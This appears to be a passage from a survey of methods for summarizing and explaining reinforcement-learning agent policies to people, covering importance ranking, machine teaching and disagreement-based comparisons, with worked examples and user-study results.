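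Sequeira and Gervasio also grouped 1,000 recordings of an agent playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, using only the average scores on these measures. All 70 recordings in one group showed the same successful tactic of sending the ball behind the wall, and all 63 in another showed the agent losing a life in the same way. A summary would need only one clip from each of these groups. The researchers did not test any of this with viewers, so the evidence that interestingness helps people comes from the simpler Frogger agents.

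### Replacing the agent's action with a default

Apart from simple counts of what the agent did, the measures so far depend on its values, its action probabilities or its predictions of what will happen next. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the agent as a black box and tests how well it performs when a simple *default action*, such as repeating its previous action, replaces its own choice in some states. If the agent does just as well with the default, its decision there was unimportant.

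Testing every possible combination of states would take far too long, so their program groups similar states and runs the agent many times. On the first visit to each group in a run, it randomly chooses whether the agent will use its own action or the default action in that group for the rest of the run. It records whether the run passed a test that the user chooses, such as earning more than a certain reward. The program turns these records into a ranking with four formulas that engineers use in software testing to locate faulty lines of code.

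A simple difference in pass rates is enough to show the idea. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 640 deliveries, and its default action is to drive forward. A delivery passes if it arrives on time without an accident. Every delivery involves corridors, junctions and a person, and a quarter also involve stairs. In each kind of state, the robot uses the default half the time, independently of the others. Driving forward into a person or over the stairs always makes the delivery fail. Driving forward at a junction makes half of the otherwise successful deliveries late.

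| State | Passed with own action | Passed with default | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 105 of 320 | 105 of 320 | 0 |
| Junction | 140 of 320 | 70 of 320 | 22 |
| Person in path | 210 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 66 |
| Top of stairs | 30 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 38 |

The corridor scores zero because the robot's own action there is the same as the default, driving forward. The default is equally disastrous with the person and at the stairs, but the stairs score lower because half of the runs in which the robot handles them correctly still fail when it hits a person. Using the default less often would reduce this interference, but the program would then need more runs to collect enough cases.

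The ranking also depends on the default. If the default were to stop, the state with the person would score zero, since the robot already stops there. The corridor would become crucial, because a robot that stops whenever it is in a corridor never delivers anything. The robot's action values show only a small loss for stopping there because they measure the effect of stopping once.

Pouget and colleagues checked their ranking by building *pruned* policies, which keep the agent's own action in the top-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pruned policy recovered 90 percent of the original performance with 31 percent of the states kept, compared with 65 percent when states were ranked at random. But in six of 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90 percent, because the test runs had missed too many of the states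 the agent would meet. Pouget and colleagues did not test whether the ranking helps people understand an agent.

They found that in CartPole, a strong policy and a weak one chose the same action 80 percent of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states. The two differed mostly in lower-ranked states, so a summary made of clips of the most important decisions could make them look nearly alike.

### Choosing examples for someone who may take over

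A supervisor who watches a self-driving car needs to know when to take the wheel. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) models this situation by letting the person take control for h steps, with a penalty of c for each takeover. Intervening is worthwhile only if the person would gain more than c. The best summary leads to the most beneficial takeovers. It should expose the agent's weaknesses, but it may also need to show dangerous situations that the agent handles well, so that the supervisor doesn't intervene needlessly.

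This objective is hard to calculate because it depends on what the person would do and how they would interpret the clips. Menkes and colleagues propose three substitutes. The first is how much a summary reduces uncertainty about the agent's action values, and the second is how accurately a program can estimate those values from the summary. The third is how well a program trained only on the summary predicts the agent's actions in other recordings. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of the best summaries found so far, to search for one that scores well.

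The experiment tested only the third score. The agent drove on a simulated four-lane highway, competently in three lanes but badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or only braked. Participants watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low score. They then answered ten questions by choosing in which of two paused scenes they would take control. Five of the questions had a correct answer. Among the 160 participants, those who had seen high-scoring summaries did significantly better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize that they should intervene in the left lane.

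The result shows that a good summary of this kind is better than a poor one, but Menkes and colleagues did not compare it with random clips or with HIGHLIGHTS. The score they tested leaves out h, c and the driver's own ability. It also rewards accurate prediction everywhere, although they argue that this can be the wrong aim. Predicting that a car will change lanes pointlessly on an empty road is of little use to a supervisor, however common empty roads are. In an earlier pilot study, they found that collisions dominated people's impressions. Participants who saw a crash in a summary tended to match it with other crash scenes, even if the agents drove at different speeds or changed lanes differently.

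### Coverage against stakes

When the budget is small, every selection rule has to trade coverage of common states against coverage of dangerous ones, as with the empty road. Suppose a summary of the warehouse robot has room for two clips, each showing a different kind of state. Choosing by frequency gives the corridor and the junction, which make up 90 percent of the robot's steps but include none of its dangerous moments. Choosing by the gap between the best and worst action values gives the person and the stairs, which make up the other 10 percent and show none of the robot's ordinary work.

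One compromise is to multiply each state's share of steps by its gap. This gives 1.44 for the person, 0.50 for the junction, 0.32 for the stairs and 0.21 for the corridor, or 2.47 in total. For each of four ways of choosing two clips, the table shows the share of the robot's time and the share of this total that the clips represent.

| Selection rule | Clips | Share of steps | Share of weighted stakes |
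|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Corridor, junction | 90% | 29% |
| Gap between best and worst | Person, stairs | 10% | 71% |
| Frequency multiplied by gap | Person, junction | 28% | 79% |
| Most frequent and least frequent | Corridor, stairs | 72% | 21% |

Multiplying does best on the last measure because that is what it maximizes, but it omits the stairs, where a rare mistake could destroy the robot. Pairing the most common state with the rarest, as in the mixture that did well in Frogger, includes the stairs but omits the person. A manager planning delivery routes might reasonably prefer the first summary, while someone who works beside the robot might prefer the second. With a third clip, multiplying would add the stairs and leave out only the corridor, where the robot spends most of its time and a mistake would do the least harm.

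## Choosing examples from which the policy can be reconstructed

Menkes and colleagues scored a summary by how well a program trained only on its clips could predict the agent's other actions. Their score is an instance of *machine teaching*, in which a program already has a rule and looks for examples from which a particular kind of learner would work it out. Ordinary machine learning goes the other way, from examples to the rule. For a policy summary, the rule is the agent's policy and the learner is the viewer.

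Lage and colleagues state the problem as choosing the set T of k state-action pairs that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the viewer reasons, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a viewer would infer from the summary T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are. It can be the share of states outside the summary in which the viewer would predict the right action, or it can depend on the difference in reward between the two policies.

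Checking every possible set would take too long, so most methods search *greedily*, adding one example at a time and always choosing the one that helps most. They also require knowledge of the reward the learner should recover and how the learner reasons, as *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* makes explicit. The agent's designer usually knows the reward but has to guess how people reason.

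### Inferring a reward from the agent's choices

One guess is that viewers reason from the agent's goals, using an informal kind of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward from behavior.

To make this precise, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The list φ(s) describes the state, for example whether the robot is on carpet, and w gives the weight of each feature. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The policy is optimal for the weights w if, for every state s, every action a that the agent takes there and every alternative b,

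w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

The agent's action must earn at least as much reward as any alternative. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a *half-space*. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the policy's *behavioral equivalence class*. The viewer only has to find some reward in this class. No amount of behavior could identify the true one, because doubling every weight, for example, changes nothing the agent does. A summary supplies only the inequalities for the states it shows, so it usually leaves a larger set of rewards possible.

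Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point for each step and another c points for each carpet cell it crosses, with no discounting. The viewer knows all this except the value of c. Three clips each show the robot choosing between crossing one carpet cell and going around it.

| Extra steps to go around | What the robot does | What the viewer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Goes around | c is at least 2 |
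| 4 | Crosses | c is at most 4 |
| 1 | Goes around | c is at least 1, which adds nothing |

In the first clip, going around means two more steps and one fewer carpet cell than crossing. With weights of −1 per step and −c per carpet cell, the inequality is (−1)(2) + (−c)(−1) ≥ 0, or c ≥ 2. After all three clips, the viewer knows that c is between 2 and 4 and can predict that the robot will cross the carpet if going around takes 5 extra steps. If going around takes 3 extra steps, the viewer can't tell, because the robot would cross if c were 2.5 and go around if c were 3.5.

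Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), an algorithm that avoids useless clips like the third one. It first lists the inequalities for the whole policy and removes the redundant ones. It then generates trajectories from each possible starting state and checks which of the remaining inequalities each trajectory implies. Finally, it repeatedly picks the trajectory that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, until none are left.

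Suppose that c is really 3.5 and that the building has places where going around takes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 extra steps. The robot goes around in the first three and crosses in the other two. Two of the five inequalities, c ≥ 3 and c ≤ 4, imply the rest, so SCOT would show the robot going around at 3 and crossing at 4. From these two clips, the viewer can predict all five choices. An importance score would rank both clips near the bottom, because the robot would lose only half a point by making the wrong choice in either.

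Greedy covering does not always find the smallest summary. Suppose there are six inequalities, and one trajectory covers the first three, another covers the last three, and a third covers two from each group. The program picks the third trajectory first because it covers four, and then needs both of the others, although those two would have been enough on their own. Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best solution for several standard learning algorithms, if the demonstrations contain no errors. In greedy covering, this means the first k trajectories chosen cover at least 63 percent as many inequalities as the best k could.

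An older algorithm, which Cakmak and Lopes published in 2012, chose the demonstrations that most reduced the volume of the remaining set of weights. It can stop too early when two actions are equally good in a state and the demonstrations include both. The inequalities then force the two actions' values to be equal, so the remaining weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, even though many different rewards are still possible. Brown and Niekum compared the algorithms on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. In its most thorough setting, the older algorithm took almost three hours and chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average, and a program that learned from them acted wrongly in 19 percent of states. SCOT chose 17.2 pairs in about a second, and the error rate was 0.7 percent.

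So even a flawless learner needed about 17 examples for a small grid, more than many viewers would want to study. Lage and colleagues adapted SCOT to a fixed budget by stopping it when the summary was full. If SCOT finished early, they filled the remaining places with random trajectories.

A viewer can also infer more from a summary if they know how its clips were chosen. Suppose a SCOT summary of the carpet decisions showed only the robot going around when that takes 2 extra steps and crossing when going around would take 4. A viewer who knew the method could conclude that the building has no place where going around takes 3 extra steps, because SCOT would have shown what the robot does there. Brown and Niekum built a learning program that uses roughly this kind of inference, favoring rewards that make the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task,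 it learned more efficiently than a standard program.

The same summary would not be enough if the robot moved to a building that did have such a place. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends SCOT by choosing the environments as well as the examples, so that the learned reward still works when the environment's dynamics change. However, the method teaches a reward-learning program, and a person may not draw inferences as reliably.

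### Viewers who cannot tell similar paths apart

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, examined what happens when viewers infer rewards imperfectly. In their simulation, a self-driving car shared a three-lane highway with one other car, and the viewer had to learn how it weighed keeping its distance against other aims, such as reaching its goal and avoiding sharp changes of speed. A perfect learner would need only one example, because in the traffic situation the program selected, any other set of weights the program considered would have produced a slightly different path. A person would be unlikely to notice the difference.

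They therefore tried five models of an imperfect viewer. In some, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if the best path under those weights differs from the observed path by more than a threshold. In others, the viewer considers every set of weights possible, but less likely the more the paths differ. The models measure this difference by the rewards of the two paths, the physical distance between them, or whether the car uses the same broad strategy in both, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it.

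The researchers recruited 191 people and analyzed the results of the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched examples selected under one of the models, then tried to identify the car's path among four options in six new situations. The score combined accuracy with confidence, so a confident mistake lowered it heavily. The model with a threshold on physical distance produced the highest scores of the five. It significantly beat the perfect-learner model (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues chose it for this comparison because it had scored highest, which exaggerates its advantage. In a follow-up with new participants, it did not significantly beat eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

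The number of examples had almost no relation to how well participants did, but the range of strategies in them mattered a great deal. If participants had seen the car merge ahead of another car but never behind one, they tended to expect it to always merge ahead. They did worse on situations where it merged behind than if they had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then added examples until every strategy appeared at least once. The best model now significantly outperformed random situations (p = 0.049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is only just significant, and the researchers note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

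A viewer who inferred rewards would not make the mistake about merging. They would realize that the car merged ahead because there was room, and that it might not do so in heavier traffic. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward inference alone does not describe how people generalize, and suggest that viewers may also copy the behavior they have seen.

### Predicting actions from similar states

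Lage and colleagues developed a selection method for viewers who predict by copying. They model such a viewer with a form of *imitation learning*, which predicts actions directly from actions in similar states, without modeling a goal. The model treats every recorded state as a point in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. It labels each state in the summary with its known action and spreads these labels through the network. For each action, a state outside the summary gets the average of its neighbors' scores, weighted by similarity.

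For example, suppose a summary shows the warehouse robot stopping for a person 1 meter ahead and driving down an empty corridor. Two states are missing, one with a person 3 meters ahead and the other with a person 8 meters ahead. The similarity is 3 between the 1-meter and 3-meter states, 1 between the 3-meter and 8-meter states, and 3 between the 8-meter state and the empty corridor. All other similarities are zero. If x is the score for stopping at 3 meters and y the score for stopping at 8, then

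x = (3 × 1 + 1 × y) / 4 and y = (1 × x + 3 × 0) / 4

The solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the modeled viewer predicts that the robot will stop at 3 meters and drive on at 8.

To build the summary, the program tries adding each remaining state with its true action, spreads the labels again and counts the wrong predictions. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors and repeats this until the summary is full. Suppose the robot also stops at 8 meters. Adding the 3-meter state would raise y only to 0.25, so the prediction for 8 meters would still be wrong. Adding the 8-meter state leaves no errors, so the program chooses it.

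This method needs no reward function or action values, but it needs a measure of similarity that matches the viewer's. It also counts all errors equally, so a wrong prediction at the top of the stairs matters no more than one in an open corridor.

### When the assumed viewer is the wrong one

Lage and colleagues used three tasks to test whether a summary designed for one kind of viewer also works for the other. In the first, an agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid of colored tiles whose rewards range from −100 to 100. The second is a small Pac-Man board with one food pellet and one ghost. The third simulates HIV treatment, where the agent reads six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give, if any. They made summaries with both methods and had both kinds of simulated viewer reconstruct the policy from each, repeating this 75 times with different random starting points. The summaries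 contained 24 states in the grid and HIV tasks and 12 in Pac-Man.

When each simulated viewer had a summary designed for it, the imitator predicted actions more accurately in the HIV and Pac-Man tasks, and the reward-inferring viewer did so in the grid. Both generally did best with their own kind of summary, and a mismatch often reduced accuracy severely. In Pac-Man, however, the reward-inferring viewer did about as well with either summary. In the HIV task, the imitator predicted many actions wrongly from one of the reward-based summaries, yet the policy it reconstructed earned almost as much reward as the original.

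Earlier simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) showed that some summaries are less affected by a mismatch than others. In Pac-Man, the imitator did better with reward-based summaries made of two-step trajectories than with those made of longer ones. In the grid, no summary worked well for both viewers. A designer who doesn't know how people will reason could look for a summary that works reasonably well either way, but in some tasks there may not be one.

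For the human study, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one summary of either the grid agent or the HIV agent, with the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers disguised. The summary stayed on the screen while they predicted the agent's action in nine other states. The table gives the share of correct predictions in these nine states by the two simulated viewers and by the participants. Random guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid.

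| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward inference | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | Reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, people predicted significantly more accurately with the summary designed for imitation. This fits how they said they made their predictions, since 78 percent described comparing the new states with those in the summary and only one person described inferring a goal. With the reward-based summary, they were as inaccurate as the simulated imitator.

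The choice of summary made no significant difference in the grid. About 27 percent of participants described inferring a goal and 15 percent described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal got 66 percent of the predictions right, compared with 27 percent for the imitators. But even the participants who inferred a goal did no better with the summary designed for that kind of reasoning. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that only tile color mattered. A summary that suits the viewer's kind of reasoning can still fail if the viewer applies that reasoning to the wrong features.

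The HIV result shows that a mismatch can make real viewers do worse, but not how often this happens. Lage and colleagues used one summary of each kind per task and deliberately chose summaries and test states for which the simulations had shown a large effect of mismatch. The two HIV summaries also differed in format, with separate states in the imitation summary and short trajectories in the reward-based one, so people may have found one easier to read.

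### Choosing examples by what the viewer expects

A selection method can also adapt to what the viewer has learned so far. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) still assumes that viewers infer rewards, but borrows techniques from human teaching, such as moving from easier to harder examples. In the study, favoring simple examples and visible patterns improved people's performance.

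SCOT judges how informative an example is by comparing the robot's path with paths on which it takes one different action and then returns to its usual policy. On one such path, the robot might step aside to avoid the carpet and then turn back and cross it anyway, which few people would think of. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) instead compares the robot's path with the paths a viewer would expect, given what they have already seen. The program samples rewards that the viewer might have in mind and calculates the path for each one. It then chooses the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the viewer's remaining possibilities.

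Suppose a viewer thinks the carpet cost c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Seeing the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid the carpet narrows the range to between 2 and 10. If c is 3.5, seeing the robot go around when the detour takes 3 extra steps would leave 3 to 10, while seeing it cross when the detour takes 4 would leave only 2 to 4. The program therefore shows the crossing next. Most of the values the viewer still considers possible would have led the robot to go around, so the crossing is likely to surprise them.

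Lee and colleagues tested this method on 216 people in three grid tasks, comparing it with their earlier one. Both sets of demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards equally by the end. Participants then predicted the robot's whole path in new environments. The new method made no significant difference overall, but it helped on the hardest tests and did harm on the easiest:

| Difficulty of test | Correct with earlier method | Correct with new method |
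|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% |
| Hard | 37% | 44% |

Participants also reported more mental effort with the new method. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected, making them hard to follow.

The program estimated the difficulty of each test from the share of rewards the viewer considered possible that would lead to the correct answer. If the viewer thinks that c is between 2 and 4, every value gives the right prediction when going around takes 5 extra steps, but only half do when it takes 3. Across both methods, participants correctly answered 86 percent of the tests the program rated easy, 71 percent of those it rated medium and 40 percent of those it rated hard. A designer could use the same calculation to find the states that a summary leaves hardest to predict.

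All these methods choose the examples before the viewer sees any of them, so they cannot detect a misunderstanding. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests between the demonstrations. Their program represents the viewer's beliefs with a *particle filter*, a large collection of possible rewards, each with a weight. Each demonstration or test answer reduces the weight of rewards that conflict with it, with larger reductions for greater conflicts, but does not eliminate them. The program can therefore revise its estimate when the viewer fails to learn something. If someone has seen the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid the carpet but then predicts that it will cross in a similar place, values of c below 2 become plausible again. The program can then correct the answer, show another demonstration and test the viewer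 again.

The study had 206 participants, and the three versions of the teaching method used the same median number of demonstrations and tests. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward the robot would lose by following the path the participant predicted instead of its own.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
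| The same, with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43 percent compared with demonstrations alone, mostly because of a large gain in the harder of the two tasks. The middle version did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better-chosen examples and how much from practice with feedback. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the methods, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the gain.

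Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to improve on this by having people explain their predictions or correct a wrong path based on common mistakes in the earlier study. Neither exercise had a significant effect on people's predictions, but with only 39 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect.

Of the 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 mostly discussed the rewards and penalties of different features, and only two mostly referred to earlier examples. The first group generally predicted the robot's paths better. Narayan sees this as support for the assumption that viewers infer rewards. But the grids were small, with a few distinct features, and the demonstrations were designed for viewers who infer rewards. In the HIV task of Lage and colleagues, where participants compared bar charts of unfamiliar biomarkers, only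 one of 72 described anything similar.

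## Summaries that show where two agents disagree

Someone who compares two agents by watching a separate summary of each may see none of the situations in which the agents act differently. Suppose a manager is comparing the warehouse robot, now called Robot A, with Robot B, which drives forward at junctions instead of turning. At junctions, Robot B values driving forward at 8.0, turning at 6.0 and stopping at 5.5. All its other values match Robot A's. When states are ranked by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, the top two for both robots are a person in the path (18.0) and the top of the stairs (16.0). If each summary showed one clip of each of these states, the two summaries would look identical, although the robots act differently in a fifth of their steps.

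Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that separate summaries of two good agents can easily look alike, because the agents are likely to find the same states important and take the same action in them. Separate summaries can also fail when they look different. If one shows Robot A at the stairs and the other shows Robot B meeting a person, the manager doesn't learn what either robot would have done in the other's situation. Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, instead builds the summary from *disagreement states*, in which the two agents choose different actions.

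### How the algorithm finds disagreements

Listing every disagreement state is possible only in a very small environment, so DISAGREEMENTS searches for them while the agents are running. One agent, the *leader*, acts in a simulator. At every step, the program checks which action the other agent, the *disagreer*, would take in the same state. Both agents must always take the action they value most, so any difference between their actions comes from their policies and not from random variation.

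Suppose Robot A leads. In the corridor both robots would drive forward, so the program records only Robot A's path. At a junction, Robot A would turn and Robot B would drive forward. The program saves this state, lets Robot B take over for h steps, and records its path. It then returns the simulator to the junction, and Robot A turns and continues to the next disagreement. The program now has a path for each robot from the same junction.

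After a set number of runs, the program ranks these pairs of paths and keeps the best k. It then repeats the process with Robot B as the leader, because the leader determines which states the program visits. If Robot B passes through a packing area that Robot A never enters, the program will find disagreements there only when Robot B leads.

Amitai and Amir used ten runs and five clips for each choice of leader. Clips lasted ten steps in Frogger, with h set to 5, and 20 steps in a highway driving simulation, with h set to 10. The disagreement came in the middle of the clip, so viewers saw the agents move together and then separate. A colored rectangle marked each agent.

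The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and frequent disagreements make it slow. If the two warehouse robots disagree in 200 of the leader's 1,000 steps and h is 10, the program has to simulate another 2,000 steps for the branches.

### Ranking the disagreements

Two agents may disagree thousands of times, so the program needs a score. It uses the agents' action values, but these may be on different scales, so it first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

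Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

Here the minimum and maximum are taken over all states and actions. Robot A's values range from −10 to 9.0, so its value of 6.0 for turning at the stairs becomes 0.84. The value an agent gives a state is the highest rescaled value among its actions there. The program then adds the two agents' values for the state:

V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)

The subscripts stand for the leader and the disagreer. If the leader's path ends in state x after h steps and the disagreer's ends in state y, the *last-state importance* of the disagreement is

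|V(x) − V(y)|

For example, suppose the leader ends up in a state that the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the disagreer ends up in one that they value at 0.5 and 0.4. The totals are 1.7 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The highest possible score is 2. A high score means one agent reached a state that both value highly, while the other reached a state to which both give a low value.

A simpler score would use only the disagreement state, for instance by adding up how much each agent prefers its own action to the other's. Amitai and Amir illustrate the problem with this score using two cars that overtake another vehicle, one on the left and one on the right. Each agent may rate the other's choice as bad, yet a few steps later both cars are in the same place and the choice has made almost no difference. A single-state score would rank this disagreement highly, but last-state importance gives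 it a score near zero because the two paths end in the same or nearly the same state.

But last-state importance leaves out everything that happens along the way. If Robot A goes around a worker at a safe distance, Robot B brushes past, and both end up in the same corridor, the disagreement scores zero, even though the manager would probably consider it the most important clip.

High-scoring disagreements may also resemble each other. The program therefore rejects clips that start or end in the same state as another clip or share too many states with it. It also rejects pairs of paths that have already rejoined one step before the end.

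### Whether viewers could tell the agents apart

Amitai and Amir first tested whether the summaries help people identify the better of two agents. They trained three Frogger agents: an expert trained for 2,000 games, a mid-range agent trained for 1,000, and a limited-vision agent trained for 2,000 but less able to perceive oncoming cars. All three played reasonably well. An earlier experiment had already shown that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people compare Frogger agents of very different skill.

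The study randomly assigned 74 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk to one of two kinds of summary. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. HIGHLIGHTS scored each state by the gap in value between its two best actions. The other group watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos for each pair, with each agent leading in one of them.

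Participants chose the better agent significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS for every pair:

| Pair of agents | Average game scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 0.000017 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 0.018 |

HIGHLIGHTS viewers had difficulty even with the expert, apparently because one clip made it look indecisive, although it scored about twice as much as the others. The correct answer for the last pair is less certain than for the other two, because each average comes from only ten games and a difference of 5,000 points could be partly luck.

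The experiment doesn't show why DISAGREEMENTS worked better. The DISAGREEMENTS viewers saw different states from the HIGHLIGHTS viewers, but they also saw both agents on one screen, starting from the same situation. Showing both agents starting from the same randomly chosen states might have produced some of the same benefit. A third group watching such videos would have separated the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the side-by-side display.

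The second experiment tested whether viewers could recognize what each agent prioritized. Three highway agents all received rewards for avoiding collisions. *ClearLane* was also rewarded for driving fast with a clear road ahead, *SocialDistance* for staying far from the nearest vehicles, and *FastRight* for driving fast in the rightmost lane. The 45 participants saw both kinds of summary in random order. They compared the agents in pairs, answering two questions per pair about which agent showed a certain trait more strongly. Amitai and Amir left out the pair of ClearLane and SocialDistance because their rewards were similar.

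Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS when comparing FastRight with SocialDistance (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show SocialDistance only in the rightmost lane. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. But with 45 participants and four questions, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

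Participants had no clear preference either, and most considered the methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant information, while more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly in either experiment, so the Frogger viewers who chose better were not noticeably more confident in their choices.

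### Differences in ability and differences in priorities

The scoring formula may help explain why DISAGREEMENTS did better in Frogger than on the highway. Suppose FastRight ends up in the right lane close to another car, and SocialDistance ends up alone in the left lane. Each agent values its own position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5. Each position totals 1.4, so the disagreement scores zero, even though it shows how the agents' priorities differ. Disagreements score higher when both agents rate the same outcome as worse. Such clips help a viewer identify the better player but may not show what each agent prioritizes.

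Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to isolate differences in priorities. They collect disagreements in the same way but keep only those that meet three conditions:

- On average, the agents are highly confident in their chosen actions.
- The two agents give the disagreement state similar values.
- Each agent gives a similar value to the state where its own path ends.

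The last condition excludes cases where one agent simply performs worse. The table applies it to three invented disagreements, using the suggested limit of 0.1 on the difference between the agents' values. Each pair of numbers gives the leader's value for the state, then the disagreer's.

| Case | Leader's end state | Disagreer's end state | Last-state importance | Difference between each agent's value of its own end state |
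|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does worse | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Each prefers its own result | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The paths rejoin | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

DISAGREEMENTS would rank the case with the worse agent first, while the filter would remove it and keep the other two. The filter can therefore keep disagreements that made no difference in the end.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. A cautious agent learned to slow down and merge behind the other vehicle. The researchers then trained agents with a reward for making progress, weighted from 1 to 4. They compared each of these with the cautious agent, another agent trained in the same way, and one given only a tenth of the training. The table gives the number of disagreements in 1,000 runs, with the number that passed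 the filter in parentheses.

| Weight on progress | Cautious agent | Agent trained in the same way | Poorly trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The filter gave the right answer in all 12 comparisons. With a weight of 1, the agent still merged behind the other vehicle, as the cautious agent did. With higher weights, it sped up and merged in front.

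A method can't rely on the number of disagreements, because in the unfiltered counts, two agents with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed about as often as agents with opposite strategies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates each policy with logical rules. In one game it studied, the rules of agents trained for the same task also differed almost as much as those of opponents.

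The researchers set the filter's thresholds by hand, and its measure of confidence depends on the scale of the rewards. To measure confidence, the filter converts an agent's action values into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the value, and takes the largest. At a junction, both warehouse robots have a confidence of 0.82, just above the suggested minimum of 0.8. If the designer divided every reward by ten, the robots would behave as before, but their confidence would fall to 0.38 and the filter would remove every junction.

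For the remaining disagreements, Gajcin and colleagues' program compares the states where the two agents' paths end and lists the features that differ significantly, such as position and speed, rather than showing clips. In their example, the cautious agent prefers smaller values of position, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. A developer might find this list useful, but a car buyer would probably learn more from watching one car merge behind the other vehicle and one merge in front. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations with users.

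### What a summary of differences leaves out

A disagreement summary of Robots A and B would show only junctions, because the robots act alike everywhere else. The manager would learn nothing about how they behave around people or stairs. If both robots drove too close to workers, no clip would show it. Agents trained in the same simulator with similar rewards may well share such faults, so a manager who has chosen the better robot still needs a separate summary to decide whether it is good enough to use.

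Even good summaries of differences may not help someone predict what an agent will do. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with decision trees instead of clips. Participants memorized a simple maze policy attributed to a player called Alice, then used one of two kinds of tree to predict another agent's actions. A complete tree showed the agent's action everywhere, while a contrastive tree showed it only where the agent differed from Alice and was marked "same as Alice" elsewhere.

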